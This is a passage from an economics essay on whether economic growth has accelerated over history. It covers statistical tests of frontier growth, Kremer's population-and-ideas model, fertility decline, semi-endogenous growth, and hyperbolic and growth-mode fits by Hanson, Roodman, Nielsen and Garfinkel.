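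Jones backed this up with four statistical tests on annual growth rates from 1880 to 1987. The first tested for a steady upward trend and estimated a rise of 0.013 percentage points per decade. The second tested for a single year in which average growth changed. The best candidate was 1933, but the evidence for a change was far from statistically significant. The third compared average growth in 1880–1929 and 1950–87, leaving out the Depression and the war, and found a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. The fourth found that spells of unusually fast or slow growth soon ended.

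The trend estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.25 to +0.28 percentage points per decade, and a trend at the upper end would have added three points to the growth rate over the whole period. The extrapolation from 1929 looks more decisive. If the growth rate had risen by just 0.1 of a point per decade, output per person in 1987 would have been nearly 40 percent above the extended line, but it was about 5 percent below. This is strong evidence only if shocks to output were temporary. If they shifted its level permanently, decades of mostly negative shocks could have hidden an acceleration of that size. Output's return to the old line after the Depression suggests that at least the largest shock was temporary.

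Jones found that average growth in fourteen other rich countries was faster in 1950–87 than in 1900–29, significantly so in six. The difference was largest in Japan, at 4 percentage points. But growth declined significantly within the post-war decades in Japan, Germany, France, Italy and Austria. Jones suggests that war had destroyed so much machinery and so many buildings that new investment was unusually productive, an advantage that faded as countries recovered.

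In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and Steady State Growth* (1995), Dan Ben-David and David Papell tested long GDP series for a break in both the level and growth rate of output, using the data to estimate when each country's break occurred. Most breaks coincided with a world war or the Depression. Output typically fell sharply and then grew faster than before, in many countries for longer than recovery alone would explain. This looks like evidence for a second step up in growth, but the data ended in the 1980s and the test allowed only one break, so a country that grew very fast until 1973 and more slowly afterwards would show a single rise. When they examined post-war growth separately in 1998, most of the changes they found were slowdowns.

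### One step or two

The simplest description of growth at the frontier is a step up to a constant rate. It predicts that output per person will keep growing by 2 percent a year, and it fits the record from 1880 to 2005 very well. But a close fit is weak evidence by itself. Bergeaud's constant-growth line accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of American output per person, but a similar line accounts for 96 percent in the euro area, where growth plainly was not constant. The forecast from 1929 is better evidence because it used no later data. A constant rate fits the years since 2005 poorly and does not describe output per hour well in any period.

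DeLong thinks the larger change came around 1870, a century after the Industrial Revolution began. In *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), he measures the world's stock of useful ideas by multiplying output per person by the square root of the population, to allow for more people sharing the same natural resources. On this measure, the stock grew by about 0.45 percent a year in the century before 1870 and 2.1 percent a year afterwards. He attributes the faster growth to industrial research laboratories, large corporations and global trade.

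If this is right, the growth of ideas should have been low before 1870 and roughly constant afterwards. Applying his formula to Maddison's figures gives 0.7 percent a year in 1820–70 and 1.7 percent in 1870–1913. But the later rates are 1.3, 3.9 and 2.2 percent, so growth peaked sharply in mid-century rather than staying near the average of 2.1 percent. The rise around 1870 is also less clear in the leading countries. British output grew no faster in 1870–1913 than in the first half of the century, and on Romer's figures the larger jump in American growth came between 1800–40 and 1840–80. The main change around 1870 was probably that more countries began to industrialise and to exchange goods and methods.

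### One big wave

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the fast productivity growth of the mid-twentieth century "one big wave". He attributes it to a cluster of late-nineteenth-century inventions, including electric power, the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry and the telephone. Since a country can electrify its homes or replace its horses only once, he expects growth to fall back unless equally important inventions follow.

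Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, looked for a wave of faster productivity growth in thirteen countries. They smoothed annual productivity growth to remove short-term swings, and tested separately for breaks in its trend. In the United States, productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s and 1930s, reached about 5 percent a year after 1933, and slowed over the following two decades. The wave reached Europe and Japan after 1945. A smaller wave, associated with computers and communications, began in the United States in the 1980s and was over by the mid-2000s.

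The historian Paul David had already explained the long delay between inventions and growth for electricity. Engineers had a practical dynamo in 1867, but American factories did not widely convert to electric power until after 1914. They first had to wear out their steam engines and then redesign whole buildings to benefit from a separate motor on each machine.

A wave describes growth in output per hour much better than a constant rate does. However, smoothing can produce waves from random ups and downs, and the result depends on how much smoothing the researcher applies. Bergeaud and colleagues chose a setting to pick out cycles of about 30 years. The timing of the American peak also depends on how one treats the Depression and the war. The later waves in Europe and Japan are more convincing evidence, because random swings would be unlikely to produce similar waves there a few decades after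 the American one. The theory offers only a vague forecast, with no date or size for the next wave.

### Growth by equal amounts

Thomas Philippon proposes a more radical change. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP does not grow by a constant percentage, but by a constant amount:

A(t + 1) = A(t) + b

where A is TFP and b is the amount added each year. Suppose TFP starts at 1 and b is 0.025. Growth is 2.5 percent in the first year. After 40 years TFP has doubled and growth has halved to 1.25 percent, and after 60 years it is 1 percent. The percentage keeps falling towards zero, but there is no slowdown in the amount added. Output per hour grows somewhat faster than TFP because people also accumulate capital.

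If the trend in American TFP from 1947–83 is extended to 2019, constant percentage growth overshoots badly, while constant additions give almost the right path. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), compares the two models more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the author of the 1929 experiment.) The paper makes ten-year forecasts from successive dates since 1890, using only earlier data to estimate the trend, and scores each model by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It starts with 90 percent confidence in percentage growth. The results were inconclusive until about 1970, after which the weight on the additive model rose close to 100 percent. In a sample of 23 countries from 1950 to 2022, ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger with percentage growth.

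The additive model fits longer periods only if the yearly addition is allowed to change. Around 1930 the yearly addition to American TFP rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07, with TFP in 1890 set to 1. Neither model predicted that change. Philippon finds similar changes in the late 1600s and early 1800s. These breaks account for much of the long-run acceleration, but the model does not explain why they happen or predict whether another will. Since 1930 the growth it describes also closely resembles the slowdown after the peak of Gordon's wave. An addition of 0.07 was about 2.2 percent of American TFP in 1950 and is about 0.8 percent now. The two accounts differ mainly about future growth. If Gordon is right, growth should fall back to some lower rate, but in the additive model the growth rate keeps falling as long as the yearly addition stays the same.

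A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique which found that percentage growth fits longer periods better, and that the additive model's recent success has more to do with its assumptions about errors. The 2026 paper also makes assumptions about the size of random shocks. In its additive model, the typical annual shock falls from 7 percent of TFP in 1890 to less than 1 percent today, whereas in its percentage model it is always about 3 percent. Since the American economy did become steadier, the additive model could score better partly because it describes that change. Jones and colleagues also compared simple forecast errors, which leave out the assumed size of the shocks, and the additive model still did better. They concede that they can't rule out growth paths that bend upwards only slightly. The evidence against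 constant percentage growth in TFP is fairly strong for the period since 1950, but much weaker for the whole period since 1870.

### What price indices miss

All these figures depend on price indices, as the estimates of British cotton output do. If an index overstates inflation by 1 percentage point a year, the figures based on it understate real growth by about the same amount.

New goods are a particular problem because a price index usually includes a product only after it has become common, so it misses both the benefit of the product's arrival and much of its early fall in price. David made this point about electricity, whose benefits included cleaner and better light. William Nordhaus calculated in the 1990s that conventional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by more than 3 percent a year since 1800. In 1996 a commission chaired by Michael Boskin estimated that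 the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, of which about 0.6 points came from new goods and better quality.

Measurement error could hide an acceleration only if the error had grown. If statisticians had always missed 1 percentage point of growth a year, true growth at the frontier would have been 3 percent instead of 2, and just as steady. The error may have grown slightly, because services, software and medicine now make up more of the economy and their quality is hard to measure. But if true growth of output per person had been 1.8 percent around 1900 and that rate had doubled every 75 years, like the slow super-exponential path fitted earlier to British output, it would have reached about 5 percent in 2005–22. Measured growth in those years was 0.9 percent, so the indices would have to miss about 4 percentage points a year more than they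 did in 1900.

The error in official figures may even have shrunk. Gordon argues that they missed more in the early twentieth century, when electric light, cars, running water and antibiotics changed daily life. Correcting for this would make both the mid-century wave and the later slowdown larger. In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that statisticians had understated productivity growth in computing both before and during the American slowdown after 2004. Correcting both periods made the slowdown slightly larger.

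## Why growth stopped accelerating

Steady growth at the frontier is surprising because growth sped up for most of history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts world population growth at less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.04 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.07 percent between AD 1 and 1600. It reached 2 percent in the 1960s. Since output per person hardly changed for most of that time, total output must have accelerated along with population.

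One feedback loop may explain both the long acceleration and its end. More people find more ideas, ideas raise output, and in a Malthusian economy extra output supports a larger population. During the nineteenth century, parents in the richest countries began to have fewer children even as output rose, which broke the link between rising output and population growth.

### From people to ideas and back

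Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike an ox, which can plough for only one farmer at a time. Working out how to smelt iron takes the same effort whether a thousand people use the method or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

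A general way to write this is

dA/dt = δL^k A^p

where A is technology, L is population and δ measures how inventive people are. The exponent k (unrelated to the k that measured the strength of the coal and wage loops) shows how much extra people add. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles the flow of ideas. It is lower if people duplicate one another's work and higher if they learn from one another. The exponent p is positive if existing technology makes further advances easier and negative if people find the easiest ideas first. Dividing by A gives

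growth rate of A = δL^k / A^(1−p)

Technology affects population through farming. Suppose output is AL^α and the amount of land is fixed, so that output per person is A/L^(1−α). As in Hansen and Prescott's farming economy, population growth keeps this constant in the long run, so that

growth rate of L = (growth rate of A)/(1−α)

Here 1−α is land's share of output, for which Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate. At one-third, a technical improvement of 1 percent eventually supports about 3 percent more people. In Ireland, for example, the potato let the population grow greatly in the century before the Great Famine without making people any better off (Galor and Weil 1997, *Population, Technology, and Growth*).

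Putting the two links together, and collecting the constants into c, gives

growth rate of L = cL^b, with b = k − (1−p)(1−α)

Growth is hyperbolic whenever b is above 0. In Kremer's simplest version, k and p are both 1, so b is 1 and the growth rate doubles each time the population does. Growth still accelerates under less favourable assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, p is 0, but b is still two-thirds when land's share is one-third. With the same land share, b reaches zero only when p falls to −2, and growth is then ordinary exponential growth.

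Kremer calculates that a sudden rise in population, by making people poorer, would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. This is even less of a concern over long periods, because in the model population grows in response to better technology, and income per person doesn't fall as population rises.

### A million years of population figures

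Kremer tested the loop on 37 estimates of world population, from a million years ago to 1980, by comparing population at the start of each interval with its growth rate over that interval. Each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03, and the fitted line ran almost exactly through zero. If technology progressed independently of population, the two should be unrelated. Using only the years after 200 BC gave 0.54, and three other historians' population series gave between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated b from the data, the results ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

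Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but this overstates the support for the theory because a few recent decades of very fast growth dominate the calculation. Weighting the intervals by their length lowers the figure to 62 percent. Historians also dispute the ancient population estimates, but random errors in them would tend to hide the relationship. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth.

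Another possibility is that technological growth depended only on the existing level of technology, not on the number of people. Matching the population record would then require a p of about 4. But with that value, every doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, which did not happen after the Second World War. Kremer rules out any p above 1 on similar grounds.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

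When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges that had connected the Americas, Australia and Tasmania to other regions. If people had started at about the same density everywhere, larger regions would have had more inventors, so the feedback loop between population and technology should have run faster there. Kremer compared the regions in about 1500, when contact resumed.

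| Region | Land area, million km² | Population, millions | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, with only about 680 square kilometres of land, the population died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

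If size made no difference, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and larger landmasses also offer more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The simple model fits the sizes of the gaps poorly. It reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if the loop is more than six times as strong as the one in the population figures, and it then predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to uncertain starting populations and differences in land quality.

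### Why scale did not put China first

In the population figures Kremer uses, China had 225 million people in 1750, India 175 million and all of Europe 140 million. If each country's own population determined how many new ideas it had, Britain would have been an unlikely place for an industrial revolution.

Kremer answers that a country's own population is a poor guide to its technology because ideas spread between countries. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use what others have invented. Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and immigrants later brought it farming and metalworking. On this view, the relevant population is that of the whole connected world, and local institutions, which the model leaves out, determine where an advance happens. Galor and Weil also allow for the influence of culture and public policy, and they add that food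 from the New World and emigration to it may have eased Europe's shortage of land at a crucial time.

This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the theory explains roughly when growth should accelerate, not where. It also cannot explain how sharply British growth rose. World population increased by two-thirds between 1750 and 1850. With k at 1 and p no higher than 1, that would raise the growth rate of technology by at most two-thirds, but the growth rate of British output quadrupled between the first half of the eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth. Kremer finds some evidence of a break in 1800 if he ends his data in 1960, and suggests that research itself may have become more productive. A larger world population could have made an industrial revolution more likely, but something like Mokyr's exchange between science and technology would still have to account for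 much of the rise in British growth.

### The doomsday curve

Von Foerster and his co-authors had fitted the same kind of curve in 1960, without any economics. They reasoned that people who can communicate form a coalition against nature, which becomes more effective as it grows. Their equation for world population is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. It implies an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The table compares average growth on the curve with growth in Kremer's population data, in percent a year.

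| Decade | Curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1940s | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1950s | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1960s | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970s | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980s | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Population grew faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s, when modern medicine was reducing deaths in poor countries. The resulting lead hid the later slowdown for a while. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although population was already growing more slowly than the curve. It has since fallen far below the curve. For the beginning of October 2026, six weeks before the equation reaches infinity on 13 November, the equation gives about 1.4 trillion people, compared with an actual population of about 8.3 billion.

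Population growth slowed after the 1960s while the world was getting richer, and Kremer attributes the slowdown to higher income, not to war, epidemics or tyranny. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that tests the equation, attributes its failure to the omission of finite resources. That explanation is hard to reconcile with rising incomes, because in a Malthusian economy scarce resources slow population growth by making people poorer.

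The essayist Scott Alexander popularised the idea that falling birth rates had cancelled the singularity in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He calls the essay "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy dates the break to about 1880 rather than 1960. The dates differ because fertility in most rich countries fell long before world population growth peaked. Between the two dates, world population kept accelerating partly because medicine spread to countries that had not yet become rich, so the acceleration was no longer evidence that the old feedback loop was working.

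### Fewer children, more schooling

In Kremer's model, the loop weakens as people get richer. Technology improves faster and faster, but there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Eventually population can't keep up, and income per person rises. Kremer then assumes, based on evidence from many countries, that people above a certain income have fewer children.

Galor and Weil try to explain that last step. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if methods stay the same for generations. Rapid change makes that knowledge out of date, and schooling helps people judge and use new techniques, so parents have a reason to educate their children, which takes time. In the model, each child has one parent. Suppose parents spend 30 percent of their time on children. If a child without schooling takes up 15 percent, each parent has two children, and the population doubles every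 generation. If schooling raises the time per child to 30 percent, each parent has one, and the population stops growing.

Faster technical progress also makes parents richer. Parents close to subsistence use some of the extra income to spend more time raising children, so population growth rises even as schooling begins to spread. Once they are comfortably above subsistence, the share of time they spend on children stays constant, and only the effect of schooling remains. Better-educated children then speed up technical progress, which makes schooling more valuable still. English figures are consistent with this sequence. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56, while fertility stayed high. Schooling then reached 9.1 years for those born around 1900, and annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s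 to 109 in the 1900s. But the theory is hard to refute with figures like these, because it allows fertility to rise or fall as schooling spreads.

Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, compares this explanation with its rivals. Gary Becker argued in 1960 that parents with higher earnings give up more income when they spend time on children. Galor objects that fertility fell in the same decade across Western European countries with very different incomes, and that in France between 1876 and 1896 higher income was associated with more births, after controlling for education and mortality. Falling child mortality could have reduced the number of births parents needed to be sure of surviving children, but in England mortality had been declining for 140 years before fertility fell sharply in the 1870s. Galor gives more weight to women's rising wages, which increased the income they gave up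 by spending time at home. He gives less weight to the idea that parents stopped needing children to support them in old age, because other arrangements for the elderly existed long before fertility fell.

The best evidence for the schooling explanation comes from the American South around 1910, where a campaign eradicated hookworm. The parasite made schooling less rewarding for children but killed very few of them, and adults seldom had it. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that fertility fell when the disease disappeared. This shows that parents respond to the value of schooling, but not that the same response started Europe's fertility decline decades earlier.

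Guinnane (2010), in *The Historical Fertility Transition*, rejects the claim that fertility fell across Europe all at once. He traces it to a Princeton project whose main index of fertility within marriage performs badly on simulated data. French fertility began falling in the late eighteenth century, and the average number of births per white American woman fell from 7.0 in 1800 to 3.6 in 1900, but English fertility didn't peak until 1871. If rapid technical change caused the decline, England, as the first industrial nation, should not have been so far behind France. Guinnane's criticism also weakens Galor's case against Becker, which relies on the declines having been simultaneous.

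In the rich countries, higher output stopped increasing population, though no single cause of this change fits every country. Whatever the causes, the change may be enough to explain why growth levelled off.

### The rate at which growth settles

Once population no longer responds to output, the research workforce grows at a rate n that the loop does not determine. Let L now stand for that workforce. In the equation

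growth rate of A = δL^k / A^(1−p)

the top of the fraction grows by kn percent a year. If technology grows at a constant rate g, the bottom grows by (1−p)g percent. The fraction stays constant only if the two are equal, which gives

g = kn/(1−p)

provided p is below 1. If technology grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outpaces the top and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth picks up. Growth therefore settles at g without anyone having to adjust it. This is semi-endogenous growth, the theory that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain why growing numbers of scientists had not raised the growth rate. Making each researcher more productive, by raising δ, speeds up growth for a time but leaves g unchanged.

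The size of g depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated this in case studies published in 2020. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) reports that their results imply a value of about 3 for 1−p if k is 1, or about 2 if k is three-quarters. If k is 1 and 1−p is 3, then p is −2 and growth settles at one-third of n, so a research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year produces technological growth of 1 percent a year. At that pace technology doubles in 70 years. Each researcher then adds only an eighth as much in percentage terms, so the workforce has to be eight times as large to sustain the same rate. It reaches about that size by growing 3 percent a year for those 70 years.

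These values are hard to reconcile with the long acceleration. If k was 1 and p was −2 in the Malthusian economy too, and land's share was one-third, b would be zero and population growth would never have accelerated. Kremer found very different values, 1.2 for k and 0.4 for p, by requiring b to be 1 and assuming modern TFP growth of 2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent. Part of the difference arises because he used population growth for n, while the number of researchers has grown much faster. Bloom's values would also allow acceleration if land's share was smaller. At one-tenth, which Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model, they give a b of 0.7. Alternatively, ideas may have become harder to find over time. The loop can describe both periods, but nobody has shown that the same constants fit both.

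There are other explanations for the plateau besides semi-endogenous growth. If p is exactly 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, but the number of researchers has not been constant, and there is no obvious reason for p to be exactly 1. Open Philanthropy describes a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto in which research would make growth accelerate, except that new firms keep appearing and dividing the research among themselves, and market incentives create just enough firms to hold growth steady. This requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but many markets have become more concentrated. Open Philanthropy estimates about a 75 percent chance that semi-endogenous models correctly explain recent steady growth.

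### If the number of researchers stops growing

If g is kn/(1−p), growth is steady only while n is steady. The research workforce can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but not forever. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a calculation that attributes 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s to temporary changes of this kind. Without them, growth would fall towards 0.3 percent a year.

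Population growth may not last either. A population stays constant only if women have slightly more than two children on average. When Jones wrote, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Jones points out that if fertility in the rest of the world falls to the level of the rich countries, world population will shrink rather than level off, as forecasters usually expect it to.

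The table shows what happens to technology if it is growing by 1 percent a year today, with k at 1 and p at −2. Its level today is 100.

| Research workforce | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Level after 100 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 272 | No limit |
| Constant | 0.4% | 0.25% | 159 | No limit |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.3% | 0.1% | 143 | 159 |

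With a constant workforce, technology keeps improving but ever more slowly. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, technology never passes the level a constant workforce would reach in a century. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which knowledge and living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. Using Bloom's estimates, he finds that living standards would end up only 60 to 90 percent above today's. If ideas did not get harder to find, living standards would end up 170 percent above today's.

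The slowdown could be a long way off. Jones has pointed out that many talented people in China and India, and many women, never had the chance to do research. Machines that do research could also replace missing people. But in his model, a society that lets its population decline for too long can reach a point where even the best policy no longer brings back growth.

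## One continuous acceleration or a few separate steps

The Industrial Revolution may have been the late, steep part of one long acceleration, driven by a feedback loop between people and ideas that ran unchanged from the first farmers to the nineteenth century. Or growth may have come in a few phases, each with its own typical rate, in which case the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, a change in the rules that governed growth. Several researchers have tried to decide between these views by fitting curves to estimates of world population and output over thousands of years.

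### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until 2000, describes world output as a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + …

He calls each term a growth mode. The slow modes start out large and the fast ones tiny, so total growth speeds up whenever a faster mode overtakes a slower one, as in the two-sector calculation for Britain. He used DeLong's estimates of world output but replaced the oldest ones with two other population estimates, which gave him 54 data points going back to 2 million BC. With four terms, the average error was 1.8 percent by his measure, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

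| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four modes | Largest mode from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not say what the mode with the 58-year doubling time was. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of three exponentials allows. He therefore tried a second formula, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

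Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

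With an a of 0.094, the growth rate takes about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to its new level. The midpoint is 2020, when predicted growth is about 5.5 percent a year and still rising. DeLong's series includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly. Without that adjustment, the predicted rate would still be 4.8 percent, well above the world economy's actual growth of about 3 percent a year since 1973.

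Taken literally, both formulas imply that industry existed from the start, growing unnoticed at its own fast rate. If we count back from 1903 in the four-mode version, with a doubling every 15 years, industrial output would have fed one person in about 1400 and only a fraction of a person before that. Hanson suggests a more plausible reading, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. He also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before the economy as a whole did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was still taking around a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence that organised science drives the industrial mode.

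To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. In the three-mode version, which he prefers, each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, so the next would double output every one to two and a half weeks. The four-mode version gives a doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson had given a range of one month to four years in a June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), and in the abstract of the December 2000 version he expects a doubling time of days. His dates for the transition vary too. If the industrial mode multiplies output by the same factor as one of the three earlier modes, the four-mode version puts its end in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which mode it matches.

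A forecast based on so few past transitions is bound to be imprecise. Hanson tested the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The four-mode version then predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series, while the three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth. The four-mode result is less impressive than it looks, because he chose the number of modes after seeing the whole series.

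### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single process to the whole record. In the notation used earlier for hyperbolic growth, it is

dY = (sY^(1+b) + δY)dt + σY^(1+b/2)dW

The term with s produces hyperbolic growth, δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as depreciation, and W is a random walk that supplies the shocks. Because the shocks are part of the growth process, their effects build up over time. An epidemic that delays one invention also delays whatever that invention would have led to. Kremer's regressions leave out this buildup because they add a separate random error to each interval.

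Roodman's preferred fit uses 36 estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. It gives a b of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by 46 percent each time output doubles. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047. The chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but this figure is meaningful only if the equation is exactly right. If Roodman includes estimates from before 10,000 BC, the median date becomes 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he uses ten-yearly or annual data after 1950.

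He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than conventional growth theory suggests, and does not expect output to become infinite. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as take off. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources faster as growth accelerates, until output falls to zero.

The curve generally fits the record well. Most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the outcomes the model predicts for them. But the deviations come in runs, which should not happen if they are random. Output was higher than the model predicts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, by a growing margin, and since 1960 each observation has been at a lower percentile than the one before. World output has doubled about twice since 1973. With a b of 0.55, that should have raised growth from 3 percent a year to more than 6 percent, but growth has stayed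 near 3 percent.

The predicted date also gets later as data are added. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman gets a median of 2031. Adding data through 2019 moves the median to 2047, as one would expect when fitting a hyperbola to growth that has stopped accelerating.

The model has only one variable, so it can't represent the demographic transition, in which output kept rising while population growth slowed. When Roodman fits it to population alone, the median date for reaching infinity moves to 2175. It fits output per person so badly that the median simulated path, starting in 10,000 BC, reaches infinity by 6600 BC. The good fit to total output therefore depends mostly on population, which accounted for nearly all growth in output until recent centuries.

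### World population without a take-off

Ron Nielsen goes further than Roodman and denies that there was ever a take-off from stagnation to growth. He divides the past 12,000 years of world population into three periods of hyperbolic growth: 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950. These cover about 89 percent of the time, and transitions between them make up the rest. The Industrial Revolution falls within the third period, and he finds no change in the growth pattern there.

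This is easy to check, because when b is 1, one divided by the population falls in a straight line over time. In the population figures Kremer used, measured in billions, it fell from 2.86 in 1400 to 0.62 in 1900. The drop was about 0.5 in every century except the seventeenth, when it was 0.2. The line does not bend around 1760 or 1800.

Nielsen seems to be right about the shape of the world population curve, but the curve is a poor test of whether the Industrial Revolution was a break. Britain had little more than 1 percent of the world's people in 1800, so even a sudden change there would hardly have affected the total. Growth also increasingly meant higher income per person, which a population curve does not measure. And Nielsen's own account needs two changes from one hyperbola to another before 1400, so it is not one continuous acceleration.

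### Guesses about ancient populations

For most of the period these curves cover, nobody counted the world's people or measured its output. Early figures for world output are a population estimate multiplied by an assumed income per person. Roodman uses $400 a year for 10,000 BC and fills the gaps between Maddison's few estimates before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling slightly during the fourteenth century, although Europeans who survived the Black Death became better off.

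*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, considers six sets of population estimates and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". The estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is not very reassuring because, as Roodman points out, researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures. A database that climate researchers use puts the margin of error at 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

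Population figures for earlier dates are less reliable. Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 article that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to the article's author, the author readily assumed that it contained an error. The corrected figure would be more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, which would mean that the human population shrank between the two dates.

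Such errors matter most for the question of whether growth was already accelerating before modern times. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel concludes that we can't answer it from the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The main sign of acceleration before 1500 is that population seems to have grown faster after AD 1 than before. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500 to show how this difference in growth depends on the estimate for AD 1.

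| Population in AD 1 | Growth a year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth a year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times Kremer's figure, which is well within the margin of error, growth slowed after AD 1.

The evidence for sudden jumps in growth is no more secure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence, looked for times when world output doubled in less than a quarter of the time any earlier doubling had taken. One of the two apparent cases was the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which the output estimates are at their most speculative.

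Garfinkel also ran a regression on world population up to 1700, using the equation

growth rate of population = aP^b

The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. It includes zero, so Garfinkel could not reject exponential growth. It excludes Kremer's value of about 1, but Roodman's estimate for population is about 0.5, at the edge of the interval. Garfinkel gives the result little weight in either direction because the data are poor.

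Garfinkel hoped archaeological data would be more informative. Researchers can use counts of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of population. In several regions the counts surge between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and archaeologists usually connect the surge with the start of intensive farming. This looks like a series of local phase transitions. But people may also have left more remains per person once they farmed intensively, and Garfinkel concedes that archaeologists may have dated the start of intensive farming partly by the surge itself. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that these records are almost useless for this question.

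### Garfinkel's case for a phase transition

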